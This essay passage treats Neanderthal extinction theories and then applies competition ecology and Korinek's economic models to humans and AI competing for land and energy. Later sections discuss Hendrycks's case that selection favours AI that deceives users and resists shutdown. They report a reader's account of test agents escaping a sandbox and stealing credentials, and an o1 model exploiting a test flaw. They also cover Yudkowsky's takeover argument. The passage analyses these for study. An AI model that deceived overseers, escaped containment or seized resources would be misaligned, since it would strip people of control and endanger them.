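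An obvious objection to the neutral explanation is that chance works slowly. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the species overlapped for 12,000 years in Europe and the Near East. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, their model fits as long as each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years, or 24 times in all. With an overlap of 5,000 years, each territory would have to change hands at least about once every 200 years. Newer, shorter estimates of the overlap therefore make the neutral explanation harder to sustain, though small bands of hunters may well have died out that often.

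Kolodny and Feldman allow that either species may have had a modest advantage, but they argue that in small populations chance can outweigh it, so the replacement alone doesn't prove that modern humans were superior. They also doubt the usual evidence that modern humans were culturally ahead. In the Near East the two species made indistinguishable tools before the replacement, and the burst of art and new technology in Europe may have been a result of contact between them rather than its cause. But the model takes the larger African population as given, and that larger population may itself reflect some advantage.

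### Small numbers and inbreeding

Neanderthals were scarce long before they disappeared. *Neanderthal Demographic Estimates* puts their total number between 5,000 and 70,000. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) asked whether a population that small could have died out over 10,000 years without any competitor. An Allee effect is a fall in growth when a population becomes small, for instance because people struggle to find mates.

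Popular Archaeology's *Inbreeding and population/demographic shifts could have led to Neanderthal extinction* reports that inbreeding alone eliminated only the smallest population Vaesen and colleagues simulated. Allee effects could eliminate populations of up to 1,000 if no more than a quarter of the women gave birth in a given year. When the researchers combined inbreeding, Allee effects and random fluctuations, extinction was possible at every population size they tried. They suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction simply by cutting Neanderthal groups off from one another.

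In 2026, Fotiadou and colleagues analyzed 59 Neanderthal sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Nearly all late European Neanderthals belonged to one lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago in south-western France and then spread across the continent. Cosimo Posth, who led the work, told Live Science (*Major disruption in Neanderthal history*) that this lack of diversity, most pronounced about 42,000 years ago, would have made them less able to survive climatic changes and other disruptions.

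Bossoms Mesa and colleagues analysed DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France and found little evidence of a slow genetic decline. Their DNA showed none of the signs of mating between close relatives seen in Neanderthals from the Altai mountains of Siberia, and harmful mutations had not accumulated over time. Co-author Benjamin Peter said in Day (2026), *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, that the population "does not seem to be dying out".

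The two findings are compatible, because a population can descend from few founders and still live in well-connected groups. Rogers (2024) showed that dividing a population into local groups can make its DNA look as if its numbers had recently dropped, even when they had not. Inbreeding may still have hurt some groups, such as the family whose skeletal anomalies *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) describes, but it now looks weak as a general cause of extinction, at least in north-western Europe. Allee effects and bad luck remain possible causes, since they can wipe out even a genetically healthy population.

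### Absorption through interbreeding

Neanderthals may also have disappeared by merging into the population that replaced them. In 2017, Kay Prüfer and colleagues estimated that people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get between 1.8 and 2.6 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. African populations have less Neanderthal DNA.

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) treats modern humans as an unlimited reservoir from which small groups repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities. For example, if newcomers make up 1 per cent of the parents in every generation, the Neanderthal share of the community's DNA after n generations is 0.99ⁿ. It falls to 2 per cent after about 390 generations, or nearly 10,000 years. This process requires neither a food shortage nor competition between the two species.

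If modern humans had been mixing into Neanderthal groups everywhere, the last Neanderthals should have had many recent modern human ancestors, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found none in those from Belgium and France. Mixing in the other direction is better documented. A man who lived about 40,000 years ago near Peștera cu Oase, a cave in Romania, had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. So some children of mixed descent grew up among modern humans, although his group contributed little or no ancestry to later Europeans.

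Most of the Neanderthal DNA in people today comes from the earlier period of interbreeding, probably before modern humans had spread across Europe, so it is weak evidence about what happened to the last European Neanderthals. The 2 per cent share also does not translate directly into numbers of Neanderthals. If every Neanderthal had joined modern human groups and left as many descendants as anyone else, a 2 per cent share would imply one Neanderthal for every 49 modern humans. But natural selection has since removed some of the Neanderthal DNA, so the original share was larger.

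### Climate, and Timmermann's comparison

Europe's climate changed sharply in this period, sometimes within decades, and cold had devastated Neanderthals before. Posth thinks that the groups in northern Europe died out after glaciers advanced about 75,000 years ago, but their relatives in France survived and spread again. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, modelled the land suitable for Neanderthals with much the same approach as Banks and colleagues. They found that its area held steady or grew between 90,000 and 50,000 years ago. An explanation based on climate alone has to account for why Neanderthals did not recover this time.

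Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated climate, competition and interbreeding together. In the model, Neanderthals and modern humans move across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation change, compete for the same food and occasionally interbreed. Timmermann could switch each process on or off and compare the results with the archaeological and genetic record. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. The simulated extinction was realistic only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

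This is the most direct comparison of the causes so far, and its results favour competition, but they depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes from the start that both species ate the same food, so it cannot show that they did. It doesn't specify what made modern humans more efficient, which could have been better hunting or something else. Because it follows average population densities, it also leaves out the chance extinction of small bands on which Kolodny and Feldman's model depends.

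Climate and competition may also have worked together. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) estimated the abundance of plant-eating animals in each region and compared it with how long the two species overlapped there. The overlap was longer where small and medium-sized herbivores were plentiful. In poor or unstable regions, Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon after. This pattern fits competition for prey, but populations on poor land are also the most likely to die out without a competitor.

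### What the evidence can tell apart

Climate alone and steady genetic decline both fit the evidence badly. It is much harder to choose between a real competitive advantage, a temporary cultural lead, and chance combined with repeated migration. Kolodny and Feldman proposed looking for regions where modern humans became fairly common and then declined, which could happen under neutral drift but is very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. This may have happened in Europe. In 2022 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues identified a child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin, in southern France, as that of a modern human who lived about 54,000 years ago. Neanderthals occupied the cave both before and after. The modern humans who lived at Ranis, in Germany, about 45,000 years ago also left no known descendants.

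These failures are evidence that modern humans did not have an overwhelming advantage. They don't favor drift over Gilpin and colleagues' model, which also allows a founding group to lose its skills and fail. A single tooth is far from proof that modern humans were ever common there.

Meneganzin and a co-author argue that Neanderthal demography should not count as a rival explanation to competition or environment. Competition works by lowering births or raising deaths, so it would produce a shrinking, scattered population, and a population that was already small would succumb to a weaker competitor than a large one would.

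### Overlap inferred from sites and bones

Niche overlap ρ is a ratio of effects on population growth, and nobody has measured such an effect for Neanderthals. The niches that Banks and colleagues mapped are sets of climates, and two species can live in the same climate and hardly affect each other, as an owl and a songbird do. Isotopes and butchered bones identify what Neanderthals and modern humans ate, but they don't show whether that food was scarce, or how much one hunter's kill reduced another's chances. Diet also doesn't show whether one group harmed the other by holding territory, as barred owls harm spotted owls. There is almost no evidence about this sort of interference for Neanderthals. Neanderthal bones from the cave at Goyet were butchered, but it isn't clear by whom.

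A cave layer can contain the remains of many centuries, and radiocarbon dates from this period are often uncertain by a thousand years or more, so two species that appear as neighbours on a map may have lived thirty generations apart. Yaworsky, Nielsen and Nielsen (2024) point out in *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* that the surviving sites are also a biased sample, because glaciers destroyed much of the evidence in the north.

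Ecologists studying annual plants and owls could change the number of competitors and measure the result. The closest equivalent for Neanderthals would be a region that modern humans reached late, and southern Spain may be one. If Neanderthals survived there until 36,000 years ago, several thousand years longer than elsewhere, that would be good evidence that modern humans caused their disappearance. But cold and semi-desert conditions may have kept modern humans out, and archaeologists trust the late dates least.

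## People and machines competing for land and energy: Korinek's model

In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his book *Robot* that intelligent machines would displace people much as a superior competitor displaces another species. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could no longer afford the necessities of life would die out, even if the robots never attacked them. In ecological terms this is exploitation competition, because rising prices would deprive people of resources much as one *Paramecium* species deprives another of food by eating the bacteria they share. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, quoted Moravec's passage and brought it to a wide audience.

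Moravec supported the claim with a general rule that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". This is wrong as a rule about species. New Zealand has lost very few native plant species despite its many naturalised ones, and red squirrels and spotted owls still hold part of their old ranges. His main example was South America, where he thought northern placental mammals had eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. Palaeontologists dispute this, partly because many of South America's native mammals were not marsupials and some of its pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived.

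But Moravec also noted that real markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes, and he thought taxes on robot industries could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. His prediction therefore depends on who controls the resources. The economist Anton Korinek later built a model that makes this dependence exact.

### Two populations that absorb resources

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment that people buy. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both as populations. Each absorbs resources, supplies work and changes in size according to the same kind of rule:

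L′ = G(x)·L

L is the current size of the population, L′ is its size in the next period, and x is the amount of resources each member absorbs. G rises with x. The subsistence level is the value of x at which G equals 1 and the population holds steady. Thomas Malthus reasoned this way in 1798 when he argued that a human population grows until its members have only enough to live on. Korinek extends the argument to machines, which need electricity and repairs instead of food. A machine can belong to such a population without being conscious or wanting anything.

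Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) offers horses as a precedent. People and horses depended on each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

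The same slides estimate how much of a modern economy people and machines each absorb. In mid-2018, household consumption took 68 per cent of United States output, and investment, which Korinek counts as the machines' share, took 18 per cent. This measure is rough because investment includes houses for people and often leaves out firms' spending on software and data.

### A worked example

In its simplest form the model has one product, which serves as food for people and as upkeep for machines:

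Y = T^α·(Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−α)

Y is total output and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, and Ah and Am are the amounts of work that one human and one machine can do. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. The plus sign matters most because it means that machines and humans do the same kind of work and differ only in how much each can do.

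Suppose that α is 0.5, T is 1, a human does 1 unit of work, a machine does 4, and each needs 1 unit of output to keep going. Without machines, output is the square root of the number of humans. The population holds steady at 1, where output equals its needs.

Now let people own all the land and build machines. If Q is the total amount of work, an extra machine adds 2/√Q to output. It costs 1 to maintain, so owners keep adding machines until √Q is 2. Total work is then 4 and output is 2. In a steady state, upkeep uses up all the output, so

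Lh + Lm = 2

Lh + 4·Lm = 4

which gives 1.33 humans and 0.67 machines. The land supports a third more people than before, although an hour of human work has lost half its value. The human wage is 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs, and rent from the land provides the other 0.75.

If machines own the land instead, they multiply until there are 4 of them, and output is 4. A person in that economy could earn 0.125, so no humans remain. The table also shows the results for an even split of the land, and for machines that do 40 units of work instead of 4.

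| Work done by one machine | Owner of the land | Humans | Machines | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no machines | humans | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | humans | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | half each | 0.93 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| 4 | machines | 0 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 40 | humans | 10.26 | 9.74 | 0.025 |
| 40 | half each | 7.65 | 22.44 | 0.017 |
| 40 | machines | 0 | 40 | 0.013 |

For a population that lives on wages alone, the price of a unit of work at which its numbers hold steady acts like an R*. Humans need a price of 1 and machines need only 0.25, so machines win as surely as the diatom that can live on less phosphate. In Korinek's economy, however, the weaker competitor can own the scarce resource, charge the stronger one for using it, and live on the rent. Ecological models have no equivalent. A barred owl that holds a territory keeps spotted owls out of it, whereas a landowner can profit by letting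 the better competitor in.

Machines have to be productive enough for this to work. With the numbers above, a machine that did less than 2 units of work would add less output than its upkeep required, even in an economy with no other machines. Owners who cared only about supporting people would then build no machines. Korinek describes low-productivity machines as rivals for resources and high-productivity ones as symbiotic with people, provided that people hold the property.

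The rows for an even split of the land show that falling wages alone do not eliminate people. When machines become ten times as productive, the human wage falls by about nine tenths, but the human population rises from 0.93 to 7.65 because people's half of the land earns much more. For people to disappear, they must also lose the land. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) lists ways this could happen. Machines might start with some property, or buy more because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they might outwit people or take resources by force, and Korinek points out that computer viruses already absorb resources without paying.

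### Owners and everyone else

Malthus's assumption fits modern people badly, since birth rates have generally fallen as incomes have risen. If the human population instead stays at 1 and people own all the land, income per person rises from 1.25 when a machine does 4 units of work to about 10 when it does 40.

These are averages, but most people might own no land. Suppose a tenth of the population owns all of it. The other nine tenths earn 0.25 when machines do 4 units of work, which is too little to live on, and 0.025 when machines do 40. Bringing everyone up to subsistence would take about 68 per cent of all rent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. So as machines improve, the help takes a much smaller share of rent, but the people who need it lose whatever bargaining power their work gave them. Their survival then depends on taxes, as in Moravec's caveat.

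The competitor could also be a group of people. The Darden School of Business, where Korinek taught, describes a scenario from his work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which the rich use technology to enhance themselves until they are in effect a separate species. Ordinary people would then compete with them for land and energy, just as they would with machines.

Korinek's policy proposals directly address the scarcity of land and energy. They include a regular subsistence income for everyone and steering technology towards uses that complement people. He also proposes what he calls a human reservation, which would set aside property for people to hold under restrictions. It resembles the patches of poor Californian soil where native plants persist, except that a law would keep the competitor out.

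### Three ways to avoid displacement

Korinek then allows for many goods and lets machine productivity grow without limit. He finds that the value of human work and the number of humans both tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds.

The first condition is that machines gain no property. They receive only their upkeep, and people receive all the rent from land and energy. Korinek notes that this could equally mean that people own the machines or that the machines are free but own nothing. In the simple example, this condition is stricter than it needs to be, because even half the land can support a growing human population, as the table shows. The human share only has to avoid shrinking continually. Korinek thinks large technology companies already hint at how it might shrink, because they absorb growing amounts of resources while their shareholders have very limited control.

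The second condition is that machines need none of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume. If people needed only farmland and machines needed only desert, machines could fill the desert without raising the price of food. Of the three conditions, this is the closest to low niche overlap. It is hard to meet because it fails if machines need even one input that food production requires, and energy is the obvious candidate. Some writers think AI could meet this condition by moving off Earth.

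Under the third condition, human work remains essential, with no substitute at any price, for producing something that machines need. If only people could carry out some repair, for example, every new machine would increase the demand for people, and their wages would rise. People's preference for human workers does not meet this condition. Many people would probably rather have a human nurse or priest than a mechanical one, and this could keep some people in work. But the customers would need income to pay them, and in this economy that income has to come from property, so these jobs depend on the first condition.

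Korinek's argument is deductive, and nobody has observed an economy in which machines hold property and reproduce. It is useful because it shows which facts would matter. The model compares only long-run states, so it cannot show whether displacement would take decades or centuries.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known economic objection to Moravec goes back to David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose a machine can do 100 repairs or make 1,000 parts in a day, while a person can do 1 repair or make 2 parts. The machine gives up 10 parts for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 2. If the person does repairs and trades each one for 5 parts, both sides gain. On this argument, there will always be something for people to do, because even a perfect machine has to give up one task to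 perform another.

The argument is correct, but it shows only that the person will have work, not that the work will pay for food. In this example nobody will pay more than 10 parts for a day of human labour. If the field that feeds one person could instead hold a machine that makes 1,000 parts a day, the field's owner can charge far more rent for the machine than the person could pay. In Korinek's machine-owned economy, too, hiring a person is worthwhile at some wage, but that wage is an eighth of subsistence. Clark's horses could also have kept working at some wage, but it would not have paid for their feed.

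Ricardo's result does guarantee that trade leaves nobody worse off than if they produced everything themselves. People who own enough land to feed themselves could always fall back on it, so trade alone is no threat to them. But this assumes that they keep the land, which is close to Korinek's first condition. It also assumes that machines, or the people who control them, will trade for the land rather than take it.

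In 2024 the economics writer Noah Smith made a stronger version of the argument. AI needs computing power, which people do not need to survive. If computing power stays scarce, its owners will reserve it for the most valuable tasks, and people may do the rest at high wages even if AI could do it better. In the example, a machine whose day is worth 1,000 parts is too valuable to use for cheap repairs. Smith acknowledged that the argument weakens if people also need the scarce resource, as they do energy. Scarce computing power corresponds to a resource that only one species uses, so the argument works best where Korinek's second condition holds.

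Korinek and Smith also differ about how scarce machines will be. In Korinek's model, owners keep building machines as long as each one produces more than its upkeep costs, so the price of a machine's time falls to the cost of running it. The wage for any task that a machine can do falls with it. The high wages in Smith's argument last only as long as something, such as a shortage of chips, limits the number of machines.

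### Wages as automation spreads

Recent work on wages is mostly about the transition to full automation. In a December 2025 lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that better technology and more equipment push wages up by making workers more productive. Automation pushes wages down, because the wage for a job that a machine can do tends towards the cost of the machine. In a simulation he developed with Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, because people become the bottleneck in a more productive economy, then collapse once machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks.

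The figure of 80 per cent depends on the chosen parameters, and Korinek presents it only as a possibility. The shape of the curve matters more, because it means that rising wages today would not be evidence against a later collapse, though they would not be evidence for one either. A red squirrel population can also look healthy for years before it collapses, but ecologists could check how well young squirrels were surviving, whereas economists have no equally good early sign.

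Bottlenecks could delay the fall for a long time. If a product takes a hundred steps and machines can do ninety-nine, the last step limits output and the people who do it can charge for it. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely mental work, so AI without capable robots would leave most jobs with a part that needs a person. He also expects this bottleneck to attract heavy investment in robots. Some economists doubt that AI will advance far enough for any of this to matter. Daron Acemoglu, whom the lecture cites, estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

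The predicted effect on wages depends largely on the choice of equation. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) multiplies human work by the work of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, instead of adding the two. Human work is therefore essential, because output is zero without it. In this equation, more AGI labour always raises the human wage, and if its exponent were 0.5, quadrupling it would double the wage. In Korinek's example, where people own the land, making machines four times as productive cuts the wage to a quarter. The 2025 paper has wages fall only later, when firms begin to replace people. Human work then disappears from its equation, which no longer assumes Korinek's third condition.

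In 2025 Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. Wages tend towards the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of total income tends to zero. A small share of an enormous economy could still provide a good living, depending on the cost of food and energy. In his lecture, Korinek argues that the price of work will fall faster than the price of energy, and food takes a lot of energy to produce. If so, people could struggle to afford food even as most other things become cheaper than ever.

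Not every model predicts harm. Bet On It's *AI and GE*, an answer to an examination question by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers a patented perfect substitute for human labour that costs nothing to run. Human wages fall, but output per person rises because, in Caplan's words, "only humans get to consume". This assumes Korinek's first condition, and making the substitute free to run also removes the competition for electricity.

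Governments could also keep people alive without changing who owns what, but most rely heavily on taxing wages and would need a new source of revenue. Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed in 2025 that governments move first to taxing consumption and eventually to taxing the accumulation of AI. Their proposal would put Moravec's caveat into practice, but taxing accumulation also slows growth, so competing countries may hesitate to do it.

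### Would ownership be enough?

Caplan and Korinek both treat human ownership as protection. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity but still end up with nothing. Each machine runs on software that divides its output between goods for people and new machines, which run the same software. Occasionally a small error makes a machine devote slightly more of its output to new machines, and machines of that kind then spread faster.

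Ely and Szentes assume that buyers see only a noisy measure of each machine's output. If buyers could see exactly what the software does, they would pay less for machines with the error, and it would die out. With a noisy measure, the penalty shrinks faster than the advantage as errors get smaller. Suppose the advantage equals the size of the error and the penalty equals 20 times its square. An error of 0.1 brings an advantage of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, so it disappears. An error of 0.01 brings an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.002, so it spreads. Small errors of this kind can spread in any economy that still makes goods for people, and the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines. Each machine then produces just enough to replace itself, leaving nothing to pay the owners of the electricity.

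The result holds for any imperfect measure, however accurate. But owners in the model can respond only through the price they pay. Real owners could also inspect a whole fleet and replace its software, and they would have a strong reason to do so long before consumption reached zero. The result is best read as a warning that legal title does not guarantee control over what machines do with their output.

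In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader argument from natural selection. Selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. He argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because there will be many of them, developers will build new ones from old ones, and users will copy the most successful. He expected companies and armies that hand decisions to AI to beat those that don't. Among the systems they choose, he argued, those with fewer scruples will tend to win, since an AI that will break the law when it can avoid being caught has more options than one that never will. Over time this would favour systems that gather resources, resist being switched off and deceive their users.

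Hendrycks also considered why such systems might cooperate with people. Animals help relatives and partners who can return the favour, but people are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer them once the systems are far more capable. In Korinek's terms, he describes how the first condition could fail after the third has failed.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection does not always produce selfishness. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they have often chosen docile ones. The selection of AI systems resembles breeding more than natural selection, because engineers can foresee some effects of a change, introduce large changes at once and borrow features from rival systems. Customers can also select for obedience. No species in the ecological cases had a designer, so those cases don't show how a competitor would behave if a weaker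 rival had chosen its goals.

The reply holds only if the breeder can recognise the trait that matters. An AI that only appears obedient would pass the same tests as one that is, and small errors get through this same gap in Ely and Szentes's model. Boudry and Friederich also accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one case, where very capable AI systems escape and reproduce without human supervision. Competition between those systems could then gravely endanger people.

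Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw the same line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They think systems that can evolve in an open environment may appear soon. In a further reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that today's systems are fully domesticated. He says a deployed chatbot gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on doing so.

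A reader replied to Boudry by citing a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, the agents broke out of an isolated test environment, stole credentials and carried on over a weekend without human intervention. The agents clearly escaped human limits, but OpenAI still chose which models to train next, so it remained what Müller and colleagues call the breeder. The incident is better evidence that breeders can lose control of individual systems than that AI has begun to evolve on its own.

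Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He also takes some comfort from parasites, which almost never kill off their host populations. That is a reasonable expectation for a parasite with only one host species, because it would die out with its host. Squirrelpox, however, survives in grey squirrels while it kills reds. AI systems that could build, power and repair themselves without people would depend on people no more than the virus depends on red squirrels, and Korinek's third condition would no longer hold.

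## Sunlight and space: could AI live on resources that humans do not use?

People need food, fresh water, breathable air and mild temperatures, while machines need electricity, repair materials and a way to shed heat. Machines can also work in a vacuum that would kill a person within minutes, so they could operate in most of the solar system, where people cannot live. If they relied there only on sunlight and minerals that nobody else uses, they would meet Korinek's second condition, and their niche overlap with people would be close to zero.

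But data centres and factories also work well on Earth, so Earth's surface lies inside the machines' fundamental niche. Acorn barnacles leave the top of the shore to stellate barnacles because they cannot survive there, whereas machines could operate on farmland. If machines left farmland to people, it would be because a law kept them out, they did better elsewhere, or they or their owners chose to.

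### Moravec's reserve

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) proposed keeping Earth for people, six years before he wrote that robot industries could price people out of existence. In his scheme, automated companies make everything people need, and people live on taxes from the companies. Only people can vote. The law is built into the companies' software, including human rights, limits on monopoly and a duty to help suppress any company that breaks the rules. Anyone who wants to become far more powerful than a human must give up legal status as a human and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space.

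High taxes on large or dangerous plants would also push the companies' research off Earth. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local materials to grow into a facility of almost any size. Moravec thought superintelligence growing without limit was too dangerous for Earth, but that in space it could expand for a very long time before it noticeably affected the galaxy.

Law maintains this reserve, much as repeated shooting of barred owls keeps a patch of forest for spotted owls. Moravec described how it might fail. He expected company divisions cut off in space to rewrite themselves until their built-in laws lost force. He also expected any entity there that fell behind its neighbours to be absorbed for its materials, and thought this might become routine for humans who stayed too long on Earth. He suggested that the companies' policing duties could grow into a planetary defence,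 but he expected the frontier to develop faster than the taxed and regulated companies near Earth that would provide it.

### Bardi's treeline

In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay that credits the AI system Claude as co-writer, the chemist Ugo Bardi starts from Gause's experiments with *Paramecium* and argues that machines would do better elsewhere. He expects AI to run mainly on solar panels, which compete with farms for land. In the extreme case, panels would cover the planet and nothing biological would survive. But Bardi expects the competition to be temporary, ending in a boundary between people and AI like the tree line on a mountain. Trees shade out grass wherever they grow well, but above a certain height the cold stops them and grass grows without them.

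AI and humans would divide some of the land on Earth. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and worse in cloudy tropical forests, in monsoon regions and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. The boundary between Earth and space is more important, because sunlight in space delivers 1,360 watts per square metre without night or cloud, while he estimates an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. AI would still need minerals, but the Moon has plenty of silicon and aluminium, asteroids have iron and nickel, and moving these materials into space from there takes much less energy than lifting them from Earth.

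This outcome would still harm people. Bardi expects AI to mine most of the ore that people have left in the ground and to keep some equatorial land. People would recycle the ruins of the old civilisation, probably in smaller numbers and with simpler technology. In ecological terms, AI and people would coexist, but AI would displace people to a considerable extent.

The comparison with a treeline is also weaker than it looks. Trees stop at a certain altitude because they cannot grow enough above it to replace what they lose. Cloud does not limit solar panels in this way. Even in northern Europe, a modern silicon panel returns the energy used to make it within about a year and a half, and it lasts for 25 years or more. Bardi accepts that AI could cover the cloudy regions too, but he expects it to put its limited resources where they yield most.

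That answer works only while something limits how many panels AI can build. In 1969 the ecologists Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas described how birds should spread across good and poor habitats if each settles where it will do best. The first arrivals take the good habitat. Once crowding has made it no better than the poor one, later arrivals settle in both. Space would take far longer to fill than a bird habitat, but it is farther from the mines and factories that machines would start with.

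### Computers in orbit

Whether space is the better habitat depends partly on engineering, and companies have begun to test it. In May 2025 a Chinese group launched 12 satellites that process data in orbit, the first of a planned 2,800. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. A month later it reported that the chip had trained a small language model and run one of Google's. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. At that point the computing hardware in orbit amounted to a few small machines.

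The estimated costs depend mostly on the price of launch. In 2024 Starcloud estimated that powering and cooling a 40-megawatt data centre for ten years would cost 167 million dollars on the ground and 8.2 million in orbit, excluding the chips. The orbital figure assumes a launch price of about 30 dollars a kilogram. A Falcon 9 launch costs roughly 70 million dollars and carries some 17 tonnes, or about 4,000 dollars a kilogram, so launching 100 tonnes would cost 400 million. Google's engineers calculated that power in orbit would cost about as much as power on the ground if launch prices fell to 200 dollars a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

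Bardi acknowledges that heat is another difficulty. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it can lose heat only by radiation. Each square metre of a flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 830 watts from its two faces combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. It would also need about 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels if they turned 22 per cent of sunlight into electricity.

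Even if engineers solve these problems, orbital computing would end competition only for sunlight. The satellites' chips and panels, and the rockets that launch them, would still come from mines and factories on Earth. To avoid competing with humans entirely, machines would have to make all of these things off Earth, where nobody has yet built an industry.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that if machines learn to live in space, superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), which addresses only this inference.

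He begins with how little sunlight Earth receives. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance d its light covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr². Its share is

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)²

With r = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, r/2d is about 2.13 × 10⁻⁵. Its square is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap to keep Earth in sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. The same share of 170 billion dollars, his figure for the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, is 77 dollars. Arnault will not send a stranger 77 dollars just because he can easily afford it, and the AI would likewise need some other reason to leave the gap.

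Without the gap, Earth might still not freeze, because collectors between the Sun and Earth would have to shed the energy they absorbed, and much of it could reach Earth as infrared. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so most animals and people would starve. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

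The argument assumes that at least one AI would keep taking more sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason is that if a company built an AI that ran away to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model used a flaw in the test system to start a new copy of that computer and read the answer from it. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but that is very different from a drive to collect the whole output of a star. Still, the argument needs only one AI among many to have that drive.

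Yudkowsky restated the case in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the book's website, compares people with chimpanzees. People have plenty of land without the chimpanzees' forests but destroy the forests anyway, because they can keep the land they have and take more. By the same reasoning, an AI could use both Earth and the rest of the solar system. Leaving Earth alone would mean giving up only a small share of those resources, but the AI would still have less than if it took everything.

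### When a rival finds more food

Competition theory supports the comparison with chimpanzees. For machines, energy in space could act like the extra food in Chesson's example, which benefits one species and so harms its rival.

Suppose Earth offers 1 unit of energy and space offers S units. Machines draw on both equally readily, so they leave the same fraction f unused in each. Their numbers hold steady when the energy still available to them in the two places adds up to 0.5:

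f·(1 + S) = 0.5

People live only on Earth and can maintain their population if at least 0.2 of Earth's supply remains. These figures are invented, but we can put them into Chesson's formulas to calculate the niche overlap and the fitness ratio.

| Energy in space (S) | Niche overlap | Fitness ratio, machines to people | Limit for people to persist | Share of Earth's energy that machines leave | Outcome |
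|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 | people exclude machines |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.25 | both persist |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.52 | 2.24 | 0.10 | machines exclude people |

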